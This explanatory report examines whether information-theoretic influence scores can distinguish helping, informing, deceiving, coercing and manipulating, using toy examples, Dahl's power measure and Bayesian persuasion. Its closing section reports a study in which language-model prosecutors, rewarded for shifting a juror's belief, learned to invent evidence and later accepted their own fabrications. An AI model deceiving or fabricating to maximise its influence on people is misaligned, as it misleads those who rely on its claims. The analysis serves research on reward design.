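# Can Information-Theoretic Influence Scores Tell Helping from Manipulating and Coercing?

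## What does an influence score measure?

An influence score measures how much one agent's act changes what another agent is likely to do. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, use such scores to train programs that coordinate. The mathematics comes from information theory and requires only a probability for each thing the second agent might do, so it also applies to people, robots and language models.

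People change one another's behaviour through good advice, practical help, lies, threats and guilt, and they care a great deal which of these was used. It is far from obvious that a score computed from probabilities of action can distinguish between them. This matters in practice because a developer who rewards a program for influence may get whichever kind is easiest for it to learn.

Suppose a traveller comes to a fork in the road. On her own, she takes the left road half the time. A guide at the fork does something that raises her chance of going left to 90%. The guide is the influencer, the agent whose act is being assessed. The traveller is the target, the agent whose behaviour may change because of that act. Her 50% chance of going left without the guide is the baseline for measuring the change.

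### KL divergence and mutual information

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) ).

For each outcome, we divide its probability under P by its probability under Q and take the logarithm. We then average these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under P. Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits. For the traveller, P is the 90/10 split and Q is the 50/50 split, so the result is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

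That figure can be read as a measure of evidence. Suppose an observer can see which road travellers take but cannot see whether the guide is at work. If he is, each choice gives the observer an average of 0.531 bits of evidence for his presence, where one bit doubles the odds. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q changes it, here to 0.737 bits, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. *Information Theory* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2025) illustrates this asymmetry with a coin. If the coin is fair and the rival hypothesis is that it always lands heads, a single tail rules out the rival, and the divergence is infinite. If the coin always lands heads and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair, each toss gives only one bit. An act therefore has an infinite score if it gets a target to do something that the baseline ruled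 out.

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by learning the value of another. Suppose the guide now points left or right equally often, and the traveller takes the road he points to nine times in ten. Her choice is as uncertain as a fair coin flip, which is 1 bit. Knowing where he pointed reduces that uncertainty to 0.469 bits, the same as for a 90/10 split. The mutual information between gesture and road is the difference, 0.531 bits.

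Mutual information measures dependence, whatever produced it. A common cause can make it positive where no causal link exists. For example, two travellers who obey the same signpost will have high mutual information between their routes, though neither affects the other. This is one reason *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) gives for not using mutual information as a general measure of causal strength. To measure influence with it, one has to vary the influencer's act and hold the rest of the situation fixed.

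### The score, step by step

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposes a score that does this. The paper adds this score, with an adjustable weight, to the reward each influencer earns from the environment. Below, *a* is the influencer's act, *b* is the target's act, and *s* is the target's situation.

The calculation starts from the target's action probabilities given what the influencer actually did, p(b | a, s). It then substitutes other acts ã that the influencer might have taken in the same situation, finds the target's probabilities in each case, and averages them. Each alternative counts in proportion to the probability that the influencer would have chosen it:

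p(b | s) = Σ p(b | ã, s) · p(ã | s), summed over ã.

Jaques and colleagues call this average the target's marginal policy. The score for the act is the KL divergence between the two distributions,

c(a) = D( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ),

and with several targets one adds up the scores. In the full version s includes the target's internal memory as well as its view of the environment, so that a shared history does not pass for influence. In the basic version the influencer also moves first, which keeps the effect running in one direction.

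Computing an influence score requires the target's probabilities. Jaques and colleagues first read them directly from the target's neural network during training. Later they gave each agent a second network that learned to predict the others' moves, and the agent computed its score from those predictions. This score is only as accurate as the predictions, and the researchers withheld it whenever the target was out of the influencer's sight.

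The link to mutual information takes two lines. By definition, the mutual information between the two agents' acts in situation s is

I = Σ p(a, b | s) · log₂( p(a, b | s) / ( p(a | s) · p(b | s) ) ), summed over a and b.

The joint probability p(a, b | s) equals p(a | s) · p(b | a, s). Put that in, and p(a | s) cancels inside the logarithm, leaving

I = Σ p(a | s) · D( p(b | a, s) ‖ p(b | s) ), summed over a.

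The divergence on the right is the score c(a), and the sum averages it over acts, weighted by how often the influencer performs each one. The expected score is therefore the mutual information between the agents' actions. For training, Jaques and colleagues used the score of each act rather than the average, because it lets the influencer learn which of its acts had the effect. They tried other ways of comparing the two distributions and found that the choice made little difference.

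### The average is a choice of baseline

The averaging step determines what the influencer's act is compared with. Suppose the guide points left nine times in ten instead of half the time, and the traveller responds to each gesture exactly as before. Averaged over his gestures, her chance of going left is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. When he points left, her chance is 90%, which is close to that average, so the score falls from 0.531 bits to 0.036 bits. When he points right, the score is 1.786 bits. The expected score is 0.211 bits. A guide who always points left scores zero, even though a traveller on her own would have gone left only half the time.

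Jaques and colleagues describe the marginal policy as what the target would do if it did not consider the influencer. That description is wrong in this example, because a traveller who ignored the guide would go left 50% of the time, but the traveller's average is 82%. The two match for the guide who points each way equally often, but they need not match in other cases. Against any fixed baseline, the expected divergence equals the mutual information plus the divergence of the averaged behaviour from that baseline. With the 50/50 split as the baseline, this gives 0.211 + 0.320 = 0.531 bits. A score that uses the average as its baseline omits the 0.320 bits, which come from the guide nearly always pointing left.

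There is still a principled case for the average. Janzing and colleagues picture a causal link as a wire and define its strength by the effect of cutting it. The loose end still needs some input, so they feed it random draws from the source's own distribution because, they argue, this is the only distribution anyone can observe at the wire. For a single cause with a single effect, this strength is exactly the mutual information. They wanted to treat all values of the cause alike, and they contrast this with drug testing, where researchers want to know the effect of switching from a natural reference state, not taking the drug, to another state.

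The right baseline therefore depends on the purpose. In training, averaging over the agent's own current policy is commonly used to isolate one agent's contribution and steady the learning signal. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses this average. For measuring what a guide did to a traveller, a reference state such as "no guide" seems more suitable.

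One can also ignore the influencer's habits and find the mix of acts that would maximize the mutual information. Information theorists call that maximum the channel capacity. Janzing and colleagues describe it as potential influence, and the mutual information under the influencer's actual habits as factual influence. The guide who points left nine times in ten has a factual influence of 0.211 bits and a potential influence of 0.531 bits.

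### Variants

Researchers have changed nearly every term in the formula. A score can measure how far a remark moves the target's beliefs instead of its actions. In a second version of their score, Jaques and colleagues replaced the influencer's action with a message. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists methods aimed at how other agents learn, the returns they collect and the state of the environment. For teams of language models, *The Trace Is the State* (2026) defines the mutual information between one agent's choice and a later agent's output at three levels of detail: the full response, the answer in it, and the reward the answer earns. A reward that is either given or withheld can carry at most one bit, so a score at that level misses any change in the later text that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

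Transfer entropy measures influence over time. It is how much learning the influencer's past reduces uncertainty about the target's next act, beyond what the target's own past already reveals. Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, used it as a reward in a game where two players meet in a corridor. Unusually, they rewarded the robot for letting the other player's past moves shape its own, to make the robot easier to read. Transfer entropy can fail badly as a measure of causal strength, as in a case Janzing and colleagues discuss at length. If two processes copy each other's last state, each one's own past already predicts its next step, so the transfer entropy is zero even though each fully determines the other.

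All but one of these scores are functions of conditional probabilities, meaning how likely the target is to do, believe or write something given what the influencer did. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts teammates' future states with and without a given act and measures the distance between the predictions, which is also a measure of how large a change is.

### Kinds of influence

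Jaques and colleagues built their score to help agents that learn separately coordinate, and in their games it raised the group's total reward. Coordination requires influence, since two agents that carry an object together must respond to each other's movements. But influence doesn't always produce coordination, and Jaques and colleagues concede that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe the reward as one for causal effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with predators hunting together. If one predator steps aside, this has no effect at first, but it lets its partner reach a better position for the capture. If it instead forces its partner off course, its influence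 is strong and the team misses the better capture.

"Non-cooperative" covers several different things, which need separate names. Informing is changing behaviour by giving the target true and relevant evidence, as when the guide tells the traveller that the bridge on the right-hand road is down, and it is. Deceiving is changing behaviour by deliberately causing false beliefs, as when the guide says the bridge is down but knows it is sound. Coercing is getting compliance by threatening to make refusal worse for the target, as when the guide threatens to set a dog on the traveller if she turns right. Helping is acting so that the target is better able to get what she wants, whether or not her beliefs change. If the traveller wants to take the left-hand road, the guide helps her by dragging a fallen tree off it before she arrives, even if she never learns that the tree was there.

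Manipulating is harder to define. A working definition is influence that works through a fault in the target's reasoning, attention or emotion. For example, the guide makes the traveller ashamed of looking timid, and she takes the steep road on the left to prove him wrong. Philosophers dispute the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) notes that people usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but reports no agreement on what its varieties have in common. Its examples show why a common feature is hard to find. They include exaggerating an option's merits, which borders on deceiving; warning that one will sulk or withdraw one's friendship, which is close to a threat; and nagging, where it is hard to say which faculty of the target is at fault.

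The five kinds can also overlap. Informing, deceiving, manipulating and coercing are ways of changing what someone does, while helping depends on whether the act benefits that person. The guide who truthfully tells the traveller that the bridge is broken informs her and, if she wants to cross the river, also helps her.

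## Can acts of opposite moral character get the same score?

Acts of opposite moral character can get the same score, as the traveller's case shows. Her two roads, east and west, cross the same river by separate bridges. A flood has carried away one of the bridges. She doesn't know which, and each is equally likely to be gone. The guide at the fork has two possible acts and performs each half the time. After one act she goes east with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. Four quite different guides fit this description.

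The honest guide knows which bridge is out and tells her. When he says it is the west bridge, she goes east, except for the one time in ten when she mishears or doubts him.

The liar also knows, and he names the bridge that is still standing. She has never met him and has no reason to suspect him, so his words influence her exactly as the honest guide's would.

The bully tosses a coin to choose a road and threatens to set his dog on her if she takes it. He doesn't mention bridges. Nine times in ten she takes the other road.

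The shoveller finds both roads deep in snow and clears the one that leads to the bridge that is still standing. She takes the cleared road nine times in ten, and he doesn't need to say anything to her.

Each guide performs his two acts equally often, so her average chance of going east is 50%, the same as with no guide. Either baseline therefore gives the same score. One act raises her chance of going east from 50% to 90%, and the other lowers it to 10%. Each act scores 0.531 bits, whichever guide performs it.

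| Guide | Score | Chance that she reaches the standing bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest guide | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| Liar | 0.531 bits | 10% |
| Bully | 0.531 bits | 50% |
| Shoveller | 0.531 bits | 90% |

### Why another formula would not help

The scores are equal because the formula uses only the probability of each act and the target's action probabilities given each act. Any two stories with the same probabilities get the same score, however else they differ. Nobody can tell from these probabilities, or from the resulting score of 0.531, whether the guide's sentence was true, why he said it, what the traveller wanted at the river, or what would have happened to her if she had refused. A rule using only the score therefore could not label one case "informed" and the other "deceived".

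That argument doesn't depend on logarithms, so it applies to every other quantity computed from the same inputs. For example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their midpoint and averages the results, is 0.147 bits for all four guides. *IHDec* (2026) uses this divergence to measure how much one role in a conversation affects a language model's output, by deleting that role's text and comparing the output probabilities before and after. Its reasons for preferring it to KL divergence include symmetry, since neither distribution has to serve as the reference, and an upper limit, which keeps scores comparable across models. These are sensible reasons, but neither property helps identify what kind of influence produced a score.

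Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the action the target took given the influencer's act, divided by that action's average probability. When Jaques and colleagues rewarded influence through actions, they got their best results with this measure in one of their two games and with the Jensen–Shannon divergence in the other. The measure can be positive or negative, but its sign depends only on whether the target did what the act had made more likely. For the traveller, it is +0.848 bits when she takes the road that the guide's act favours and −2.322 bits when she takes the other, so the liar also scores +0.848 bits each time she believes him.

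KL divergence doesn't show which outcome became more likely. The sum uses the outcomes' probabilities but not their names, so swapping two names throughout leaves it unchanged. Suppose a client is equally likely to sign a contract or tear it up. An adviser who raises her chance of signing to 90% gets the same score as one who lowers it to 10%.

Recording the target's response in more detail, even as full text, as in *The Trace Is the State*, doesn't make the score reflect an act's moral character. If a language model always gives the same reply to the same input, the mutual information equals the entropy of its replies, which measures how varied they are. A correct proof and a libel count only as two different replies, and any other two with the same probabilities would give the same score.

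### One prompt from two senders

We might tell the traveller's guides apart by what they did, since making a threat, giving a warning and clearing a road are different actions. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where this doesn't work because the actions are the same. Both involve AI agents, which are programs that act on a person's behalf. One agent prompts its user to stand up because her vital signs suggest a health risk. Another gives her the same prompt, mainly to satisfy an insurer's requirements about how its customers behave. Jenkins and colleagues regard the health prompt as support for the user's interests and say that the insurer's prompt may be exploitative manipulation.

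If she is equally likely to stand up in both cases, the influence scores are equal. Adding the prompt's wording or her posture afterwards to the calculation wouldn't separate them. Standing up may even do her the same good. According to Jenkins and colleagues, such cases may differ in whose interests the prompt serves, what the user understands and whether her choice remains her own. A customer who signed up for the insurer's reminders, and who knows who sends them and why, is hard to describe as manipulated. If she thinks a prompt is about her heart when it is about her premium, the charge of manipulation is much more plausible. The judgment therefore depends on whether she understands the prompt's purpose, and she could stand up just as often either way.

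Considering the sender's intention as well as the score works poorly for software whose designers never intended any particular prompt. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) gives the example of a video recommender that aims to maximise the time people spend watching. Nobody planned its effect on a given viewer, but the effect is not accidental, because the system's function explains it. The essay treats influence as a broad category that includes deception, coercion and manipulation, and it holds that what matters is how the influence works. Influence can also be unobjectionable, as when a passenger warns the driver about an obstacle in the road.

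### Dahl's measure of power

Political scientists met this problem long before anyone trained a program on influence. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, proposed in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that he gets the other to do something he would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner orders all the drivers to keep to the right, and they do, he has shown no power, because they would have kept to the right anyway. Dahl turned the idea into a difference of two probabilities:

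M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the chance of the response if the influencer acts and p₂ is the chance if he doesn't.

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. (The KL divergence between the same two distributions is 6.50 bits.) M would also be 0.98 if Jones had become just as likely to read the book because Dahl truthfully told him it would answer a question he had been struggling with. For the traveller, comparing the act that sends her east with having no guide gives an M of 0.4, and comparing the guide's two acts with each other gives 0.8. Both figures are the same for all four guides.

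M is zero exactly when the response is statistically independent of the act, which is also when the mutual information is zero. Unlike KL divergence, M can be negative. Dahl imagines a father whose requests to stay home and mow the lawn always send his son off swimming, which makes M negative. But the sign depends on which response the researcher counts as positive. If that response is the defeat of a bill, a president whose backing causes bills to fail gets a positive M. The measure doesn't take the influencer's intent into account. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on votes between 1946 and 1954, they used absolute values, which removed the sign. A senator whose support made bills more likely to fail could then rank as high as one whose support made them more likely to pass.

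Dahl wrote that a reasonably complete account of power would include its basis, its means and the range of responses it covers, in addition to M. Threats, promises and charm belong under means. He used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably for his purposes, but allowed that other purposes call for distinctions between them.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, insisted on those distinctions. They complained that studies of how towns make decisions, including a later book by Dahl, used "power" and "influence" almost interchangeably and neglected force and authority. By their definitions, one person has power over another when their wishes conflict and the other gives way for fear of losing something he values more, which is close to what this report calls coercing. Force is getting one's way even though the other person doesn't comply, as when a robber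 kills someone for his wallet after threats have failed. Influence, in their narrower sense, changes what someone does without any threat of severe loss. Manipulation hides the nature or source of the demand, so the other person doesn't realise that anyone is asking him for anything. Authority is when someone complies because the command seems reasonable by his own values.

Bachrach and Baratz's central example is an armed sentry who shouts at a man in uniform to halt or be shot. The sentry has exercised power if the man halts because he fears the gun, but not if he is a trained soldier who halts because he believes in obeying sentries, since the gun is then irrelevant. The order, the weapon and the response are the same in both cases. Bachrach and Baratz also imagine a Southern town whose white residents comply with a court's desegregation order for different reasons, which a record of who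 complied would not show. Officials fear a contempt charge, and businessmen fear a boycott. Some moderates accept the court's reasoning, and others accept only its right to rule. Some people follow neighbours they respect, while many conform barely aware that there is a question to decide.

### Do the cases come apart over many meetings?

A defender of the score can fairly object that a single meeting is too little evidence. Once the traveller has walked to the wrong bridge a few times, she will stop listening to the liar, her chance of going east will return to 50% whatever he says, and his score will fall to zero. Jaques and colleagues argue that among their own agents, which interact repeatedly, a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence over time, though they note that this may not hold for one-off encounters. Bachrach and Baratz observe that a threat also gradually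 loses its credibility if it is repeated but never carried out. They add that an order has no power over a man who is deaf or doesn't speak the language. A shovelled road, by contrast, affects travellers who can't hear the guide just as much as those who can.

Suppose we measure the score in several situations. "Later trips" means she has seen what followed the guide's earlier words and ignores him if they proved empty.

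| Guide | First meeting | Later trips | She cannot hear him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guide | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Liar | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Bully who never looses the dog | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Bully who always looses the dog | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Shoveller | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The objection is partly right, since the rows are no longer all the same. But the honest guide still has the same row as the bully who carries out his threats, and the liar has the same row as the bully who bluffs. Repetition separates those whose words prove reliable from those whose words don't, so it doesn't distinguish honest guidance from threats that are carried out.

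Repetition can also restore the liar's score. If the traveller works out that he always says the standing bridge is gone, she can head for the bridge he says is gone. If she does that 90% of the time, she reaches a standing bridge that often, and his score is 0.531 bits again, because the formula gives the same result whether she follows his word or does the opposite. His lies now help her, even though he is still trying to mislead her.

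Adding another situation can separate the honest guide from the bully who carries out his threats. If the dog is tied up where she can see it, the bully's words lose their effect and the honest guide's keep theirs. Bachrach and Baratz apply the same test to their sentry when they remark that the trained soldier would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed. They also answer the complaint that their categories require mind-reading. They argue that courts infer intent from what people do, and that researchers can infer from close observation why someone complied, though there is "no simple and mechanical method" for it. This seems right, since behaviour across enough well-chosen situations is good evidence about the kind of influence.

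That evidence comes from variables that weren't in the original score. The original used p(b | a, s), the chance of the target's action given the influencer's act and the target's situation. The enlarged version uses p(b | a, s, z), where z records whether earlier warnings came true, whether the dog is loose or whether she can hear. Somebody had to choose z, and did so knowing that one guide was talking about a bridge and another about a dog. Without the column headings, a reader couldn't tell what the zeros and 0.531s in the second table mean.

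The original argument also applies to the enlarged table, because stories that agree on all its entries still get the same verdict. A liar who meets each traveller only once never reaches the second column. An honest guide can lose his influence in that column through bad luck, if a repair crew keeps mending the missing bridge before the traveller arrives, so his warnings look false.

Adding a relevant variable isn't enough either if it enters the formula in the wrong way. Which bridge is standing is the obvious fact to add for telling the honest guide from the liar, but its mutual information with the road the traveller takes is 0.531 bits for both, because an observer learns as much from travellers who reliably go wrong as from those who reliably go right. If one instead holds the condition of the bridges fixed when averaging over the guide's possible acts, the honest guide, the liar and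 the shoveller each have only one possible act and so score zero, while the coin-tossing bully still scores 0.531 bits. To separate the honest guide from the liar, one has to specify that the guide's words should match the facts, or that the traveller wants to cross the river.

*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton) describes a computer-game companion that chooses each move by a weighted sum of three quantities: the influence it could have on what the player will perceive (weight 0.3), the player's empowerment (weight 0.5), and its own empowerment. The player's empowerment is the largest mutual information possible between the player's actions and what the player later perceives. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) turns the companion into an enemy by changing the weight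 on the player's empowerment to −0.5. The weight on influence is still positive, at 0.1, because an enemy also has to stay close enough to affect the player.

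## Does rewarding influence produce help if the target is free to ignore it?

A defender of the plain score can admit that it gives a lie and good advice the same number and still recommend it as a reward. If the target can ignore the influencer and learns from experience what serves its interests, messages that don't help it will stop changing its behaviour. A developer could then get helpful messages by rewarding influence, without measuring help.

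Jaques and colleagues make this argument only for messages, not for physical acts. A listener can ignore a message, and the listener learns its moves solely from the reward it gets in the game. A message should therefore change those moves only if it helps the listener get more reward. They infer that an influential message must carry useful information.

Their restriction to messages is sensible. In a small test of physical influence, they shut one agent in a box that a second agent could open. The second agent had unlimited apples and nothing to gain from a rescue. When apples were its only reward, it never opened the box. With an added reward for influence, it opened the box in 88% of runs, because a released agent behaves differently from a trapped one. The same reward would presumably have encouraged it to shut a free agent in, if the game had allowed that. The trapped agent could not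 have ignored this influence as it could ignore a message.

### The communication experiment

The main test used two games for five agents. An agent earns one point for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them are left, so greedy picking depletes the orchard for everyone.

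At every time step, each agent broadcast one symbol from a small set, and all the agents received the symbols one step later. The symbols had no meaning at the start. One part of each agent's network chose its symbols, and only this part received the influence reward. Another part chose the agent's moves and learned from the game's own rewards.

Without the influence reward, Jaques and colleagues found almost no sign that listeners' moves depended on the symbols. With it, the groups learned faster and collected more apples for most of the training period. In Cleanup, the best results came when the part of the agent that chose symbols was rewarded only for influence, not for apples. Influence rose above its average in fewer than 10% of time steps, and in those steps the listener's next move depended strongly on the symbol. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as selective listening, where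 an agent heeds a speaker only when doing so benefits it.

They then compared 100 experimental conditions, which differed in training settings and random seeds. Agents that were more open to influence also tended to earn more for themselves. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so differences in influence statistically account for about 45% and 12% of the variation in reward, respectively.

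This is good evidence that listeners were not, on the whole, being exploited, but weaker evidence that the messages caused their gains. A training run that went well for some other reason could have produced an agent good at both reading symbols and collecting apples. Scrambling the symbols for some listeners would have distinguished between the two explanations. The higher group totals are more persuasive because they come from a comparison with training without the influence reward, but a group total can rise while one member loses. The caveat about one-off encounters also applies here, since these agents met repeatedly.

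### What free information guarantees

Decision theory gives the defence some support. Suppose a listener must choose an action a, and her payoff u(a, ω) depends on the action and on the state of the world ω. Before she acts, she receives a message m. Then

E[ max over a of E[ u(a, ω) | m ] ] ≥ max over a of E[ u(a, ω) ].

The left side is what she can expect if she hears the message before choosing, averaged over the messages she might receive, and the right side is what she can expect if she chooses without it. The left side can't be smaller, because she can always ignore the message and take the action she would have taken anyway, and she switches only if the message makes another action look at least as good. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) starts from a stronger result that Blackwell proved in the early 1950s: if one source is more informative than another in a precise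 sense, it is at least as good for every such listener, whatever decision she faces.

The guarantee holds only if the listener is Bayesian, meaning she revises her probabilities by Bayes' rule, and knows how the sender chooses his messages, including how often he would send each message in each state of the world. Receiving the message must also take no money or effort, and the message must not change her payoffs.

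The target must also be deciding alone. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) points out that when several parties with different aims respond to one another, extra information can hurt one or even all of them. For example, two farmers who know that a flood will destroy one of their crops, but not whose, can agree beforehand to share the loss. If a public forecast reveals which farm will flood before they sign, the farmer who will be spared has no reason to agree, and both lose the insurance they wanted.

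Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. Suppose one guide in five is a liar who names the wrong bridge, and the traveller knows this proportion but can't tell the guides apart. If she follows the suggestion of the guide at the fork, she reaches a standing bridge 80% of the time instead of 50%, so she benefits from listening. But the liars change her route exactly as much as the honest guides do, so they earn the same score. If liars became as common as honest guides, following a guide would be no better than chance, she could ignore them all, and every guide's score would fall to zero. Rewarding influence therefore discourages lying only when enough guides lie to make the traveller distrust all of them. A lone liar among honest guides still scores well, because their reliability gives her reason to follow any guide.

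### The prosecutor and the judge

By the theorem, free information can't lower the listener's expected payoff, but information that influences her decision need not raise it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example in which a fully rational listener changes her decision most of the time and gains nothing.

A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge values a correct conviction and a correct acquittal equally. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run, and the law requires him to report its outcome truthfully. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

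With no investigation she always acquits, and she is right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better for himself with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. The chance of a report of guilt is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of these reports concern guilty defendants, so after such a report the judge's probability of guilt is 50%. She is then indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she chooses the one the prosecutor prefers. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent.

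Her verdict depends completely on the report, so the mutual information between report and verdict equals the entropy of a 60/40 split, 0.971 bits. She correctly convicts 30% of all defendants and correctly acquits 40%, so she is right 70% of the time, as she would be with no investigation.

We can compare this with other investigations the prosecutor might have run:

| Investigation | Judge convicts | Influence | Judge is right |
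|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 bits | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 0.881 bits | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 0.971 bits | 70% |
| Highest influence | 50% | 1 bit | 70% to 80% |

The perfect investigation is the most useful to the judge, but it has the lowest influence score of the three real investigations. A prosecutor rewarded only for influence would aim for an even split of verdicts, because his report would then resolve the most uncertainty about the verdict. Several investigations produce such a split, and all of them score one bit, even though the judge is right 80% of the time with the best of them and 70% with the worst.

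A judge who gains nothing from the report has no reason to heed it, so a judge who learned from experience might drift back to acquitting everyone. The prosecutor can prevent this with a small change to his investigation. If it points to guilt for 42% of the innocent instead of three in seven (about 43%), the judge is right 70.6% of the time when she follows the report, and she strictly prefers to follow it. The influence rises slightly, to 0.974 bits. The free-listener argument requires some benefit to the listener, but the sender can make that benefit as small as he likes.

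Kazıklı and colleagues class the prosecutor's kind of policy as misinformation, although he reports every outcome truthfully and hides nothing about his method. They do so because the policy deliberately mixes states of the world, so an innocent defendant sometimes produces the same message as a guilty one. They reserve "information hiding" for policies that lump states together without any randomness. In their analysis, a sender whose aims match the receiver's reveals everything, and one whose aims are directly opposed reveals nothing useful. The prosecutor is between these extremes, since he and the judge both want the guilty convicted.

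### Listeners who misjudge the sender

A listener who doesn't understand her source can even end up worse off than if she had heard nothing. Whitmeyer distinguishes overreacting to evidence, which means changing one's beliefs more than Bayes' rule allows, from underreacting, which means changing them too little. If half of all guides are liars, a traveller who believes a guide at all is overreacting, because the guide's word shouldn't change the traveller's beliefs.

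In Whitmeyer's example, a listener believes a certain state of the world has a 50% chance of being true. She can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that gains 20 if the state holds and loses 30 if it doesn't. The gamble is worth taking only if she is more than 60% sure. She then receives either a low signal, which rules the state out, or a high signal, which arrives eight times in nine. A high signal should raise her probability to 9/16, or about 56%, so she should still decline. Instead, she overreacts, raises it to 62.5% and gambles. Her expected loss from each gamble is 1.875, so across both signals the information lowers her expected payoff by 1.67.

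A listener who reasons correctly declines whatever the signal is, so its influence score for her is zero. For the listener who overreacts, the score is 0.503 bits, all of which comes from her mistake. A sender rewarded for influence would therefore have an incentive to look for listeners like her.

Underreaction is much safer than overreaction. An underreacting listener may fail to take a good gamble, but she is no worse off than if she had heard nothing. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) adds a malevolent party who tries to exploit the agent's errors. He can make an overreacting agent's expected loss as large as he likes, but he can't exploit an underreacting agent at all. The free-listener defence is therefore more plausible for listeners who underreact than for those who overreact.

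### Why threats escape the argument

Kamenica and Gentzkow do not let their sender change the receiver's payoffs. They treat coercion, like payment, as a kind of incentive, and contrast it with persuasion, which works by changing beliefs. A threat combines the two by telling the target about a penalty that the influencer has attached to one of her options.

In the games that Jaques and colleagues used, an agent can give up one point to fire a "fining beam" that takes 50 points from any agent it hits. Suppose a speaker always broadcasts a certain symbol before fining whoever is still near the apples. A listener gives up ten points' worth of apples if it leaves and loses 50 points if it stays, so it soon learns to leave when it receives the symbol. The listener was free to ignore the symbol, and it changed its move because the symbol helped it earn more than staying would have, so the case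 satisfies both steps of the free-listener argument. But the listener is ten points worse off than it would have been without the speaker.

Jaques and colleagues don't report agents gaining influence by threatening to fine others, and the higher group totals suggest that fining was not the main source of influence. But the correlation between being influenced and earning more couldn't have ruled out such threats, because where threats are common, agents that heed them also earn more than agents that don't.

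### Training a model to shift beliefs

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues tested what happens when a language model is rewarded for changing a listener's mind. They used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each of the 1,221 cases came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could check whether a claim had any basis in it. They trained on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

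One language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had three turns to argue for conviction, and after each turn the juror gave a probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward was the juror's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A neutral juror started at 50%, while a stubborn juror with instructions to demand overwhelming evidence started at 10%. The prosecutor's instructions included a request to be honest.

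Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main prosecutor models, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. The highest possible shift is 0.9 because the juror starts at 10%. Belief shift has a direction, unlike an influence score, but a score in bits would also have rewarded this change. For a juror whose belief shifts by the smaller model's average amounts, the KL divergence of her final belief from her initial one rises from 1.05 bits before training to 2.95 after.

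Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. By the end of training, the smaller model invented evidence in nearly every game against the stubborn juror and in 73% of games against the neutral one. In one trial from before 1914, it cited surveillance video from a public house, although the technology did not yet exist. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, a house sale and a nutrition consultation.

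Wei and colleagues then asked which methods of persuasion the reward favoured. They classified 8,800 games by 42 strategies, 31 of them acceptable and 11 not, and corrected for the difficulty of each case and for differences between models and prompts. The strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief included inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and dictating what the juror should believe, but also some honest ones, such as plain logical argument. The reward therefore didn't require dishonesty. Any strategy that worked was rewarded, and the models settled on the ones that were easiest to find.

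Some of the fabrication was unintentional. When the researchers showed the models claims they had invented and asked whether these were true, the models often accepted them as real evidence. They made this mistake more often as training went on, and more often while playing the prosecutor than when asked outside that role. Rewarding influence can therefore lead a model to make false statements without first leading it to intend to mislead.

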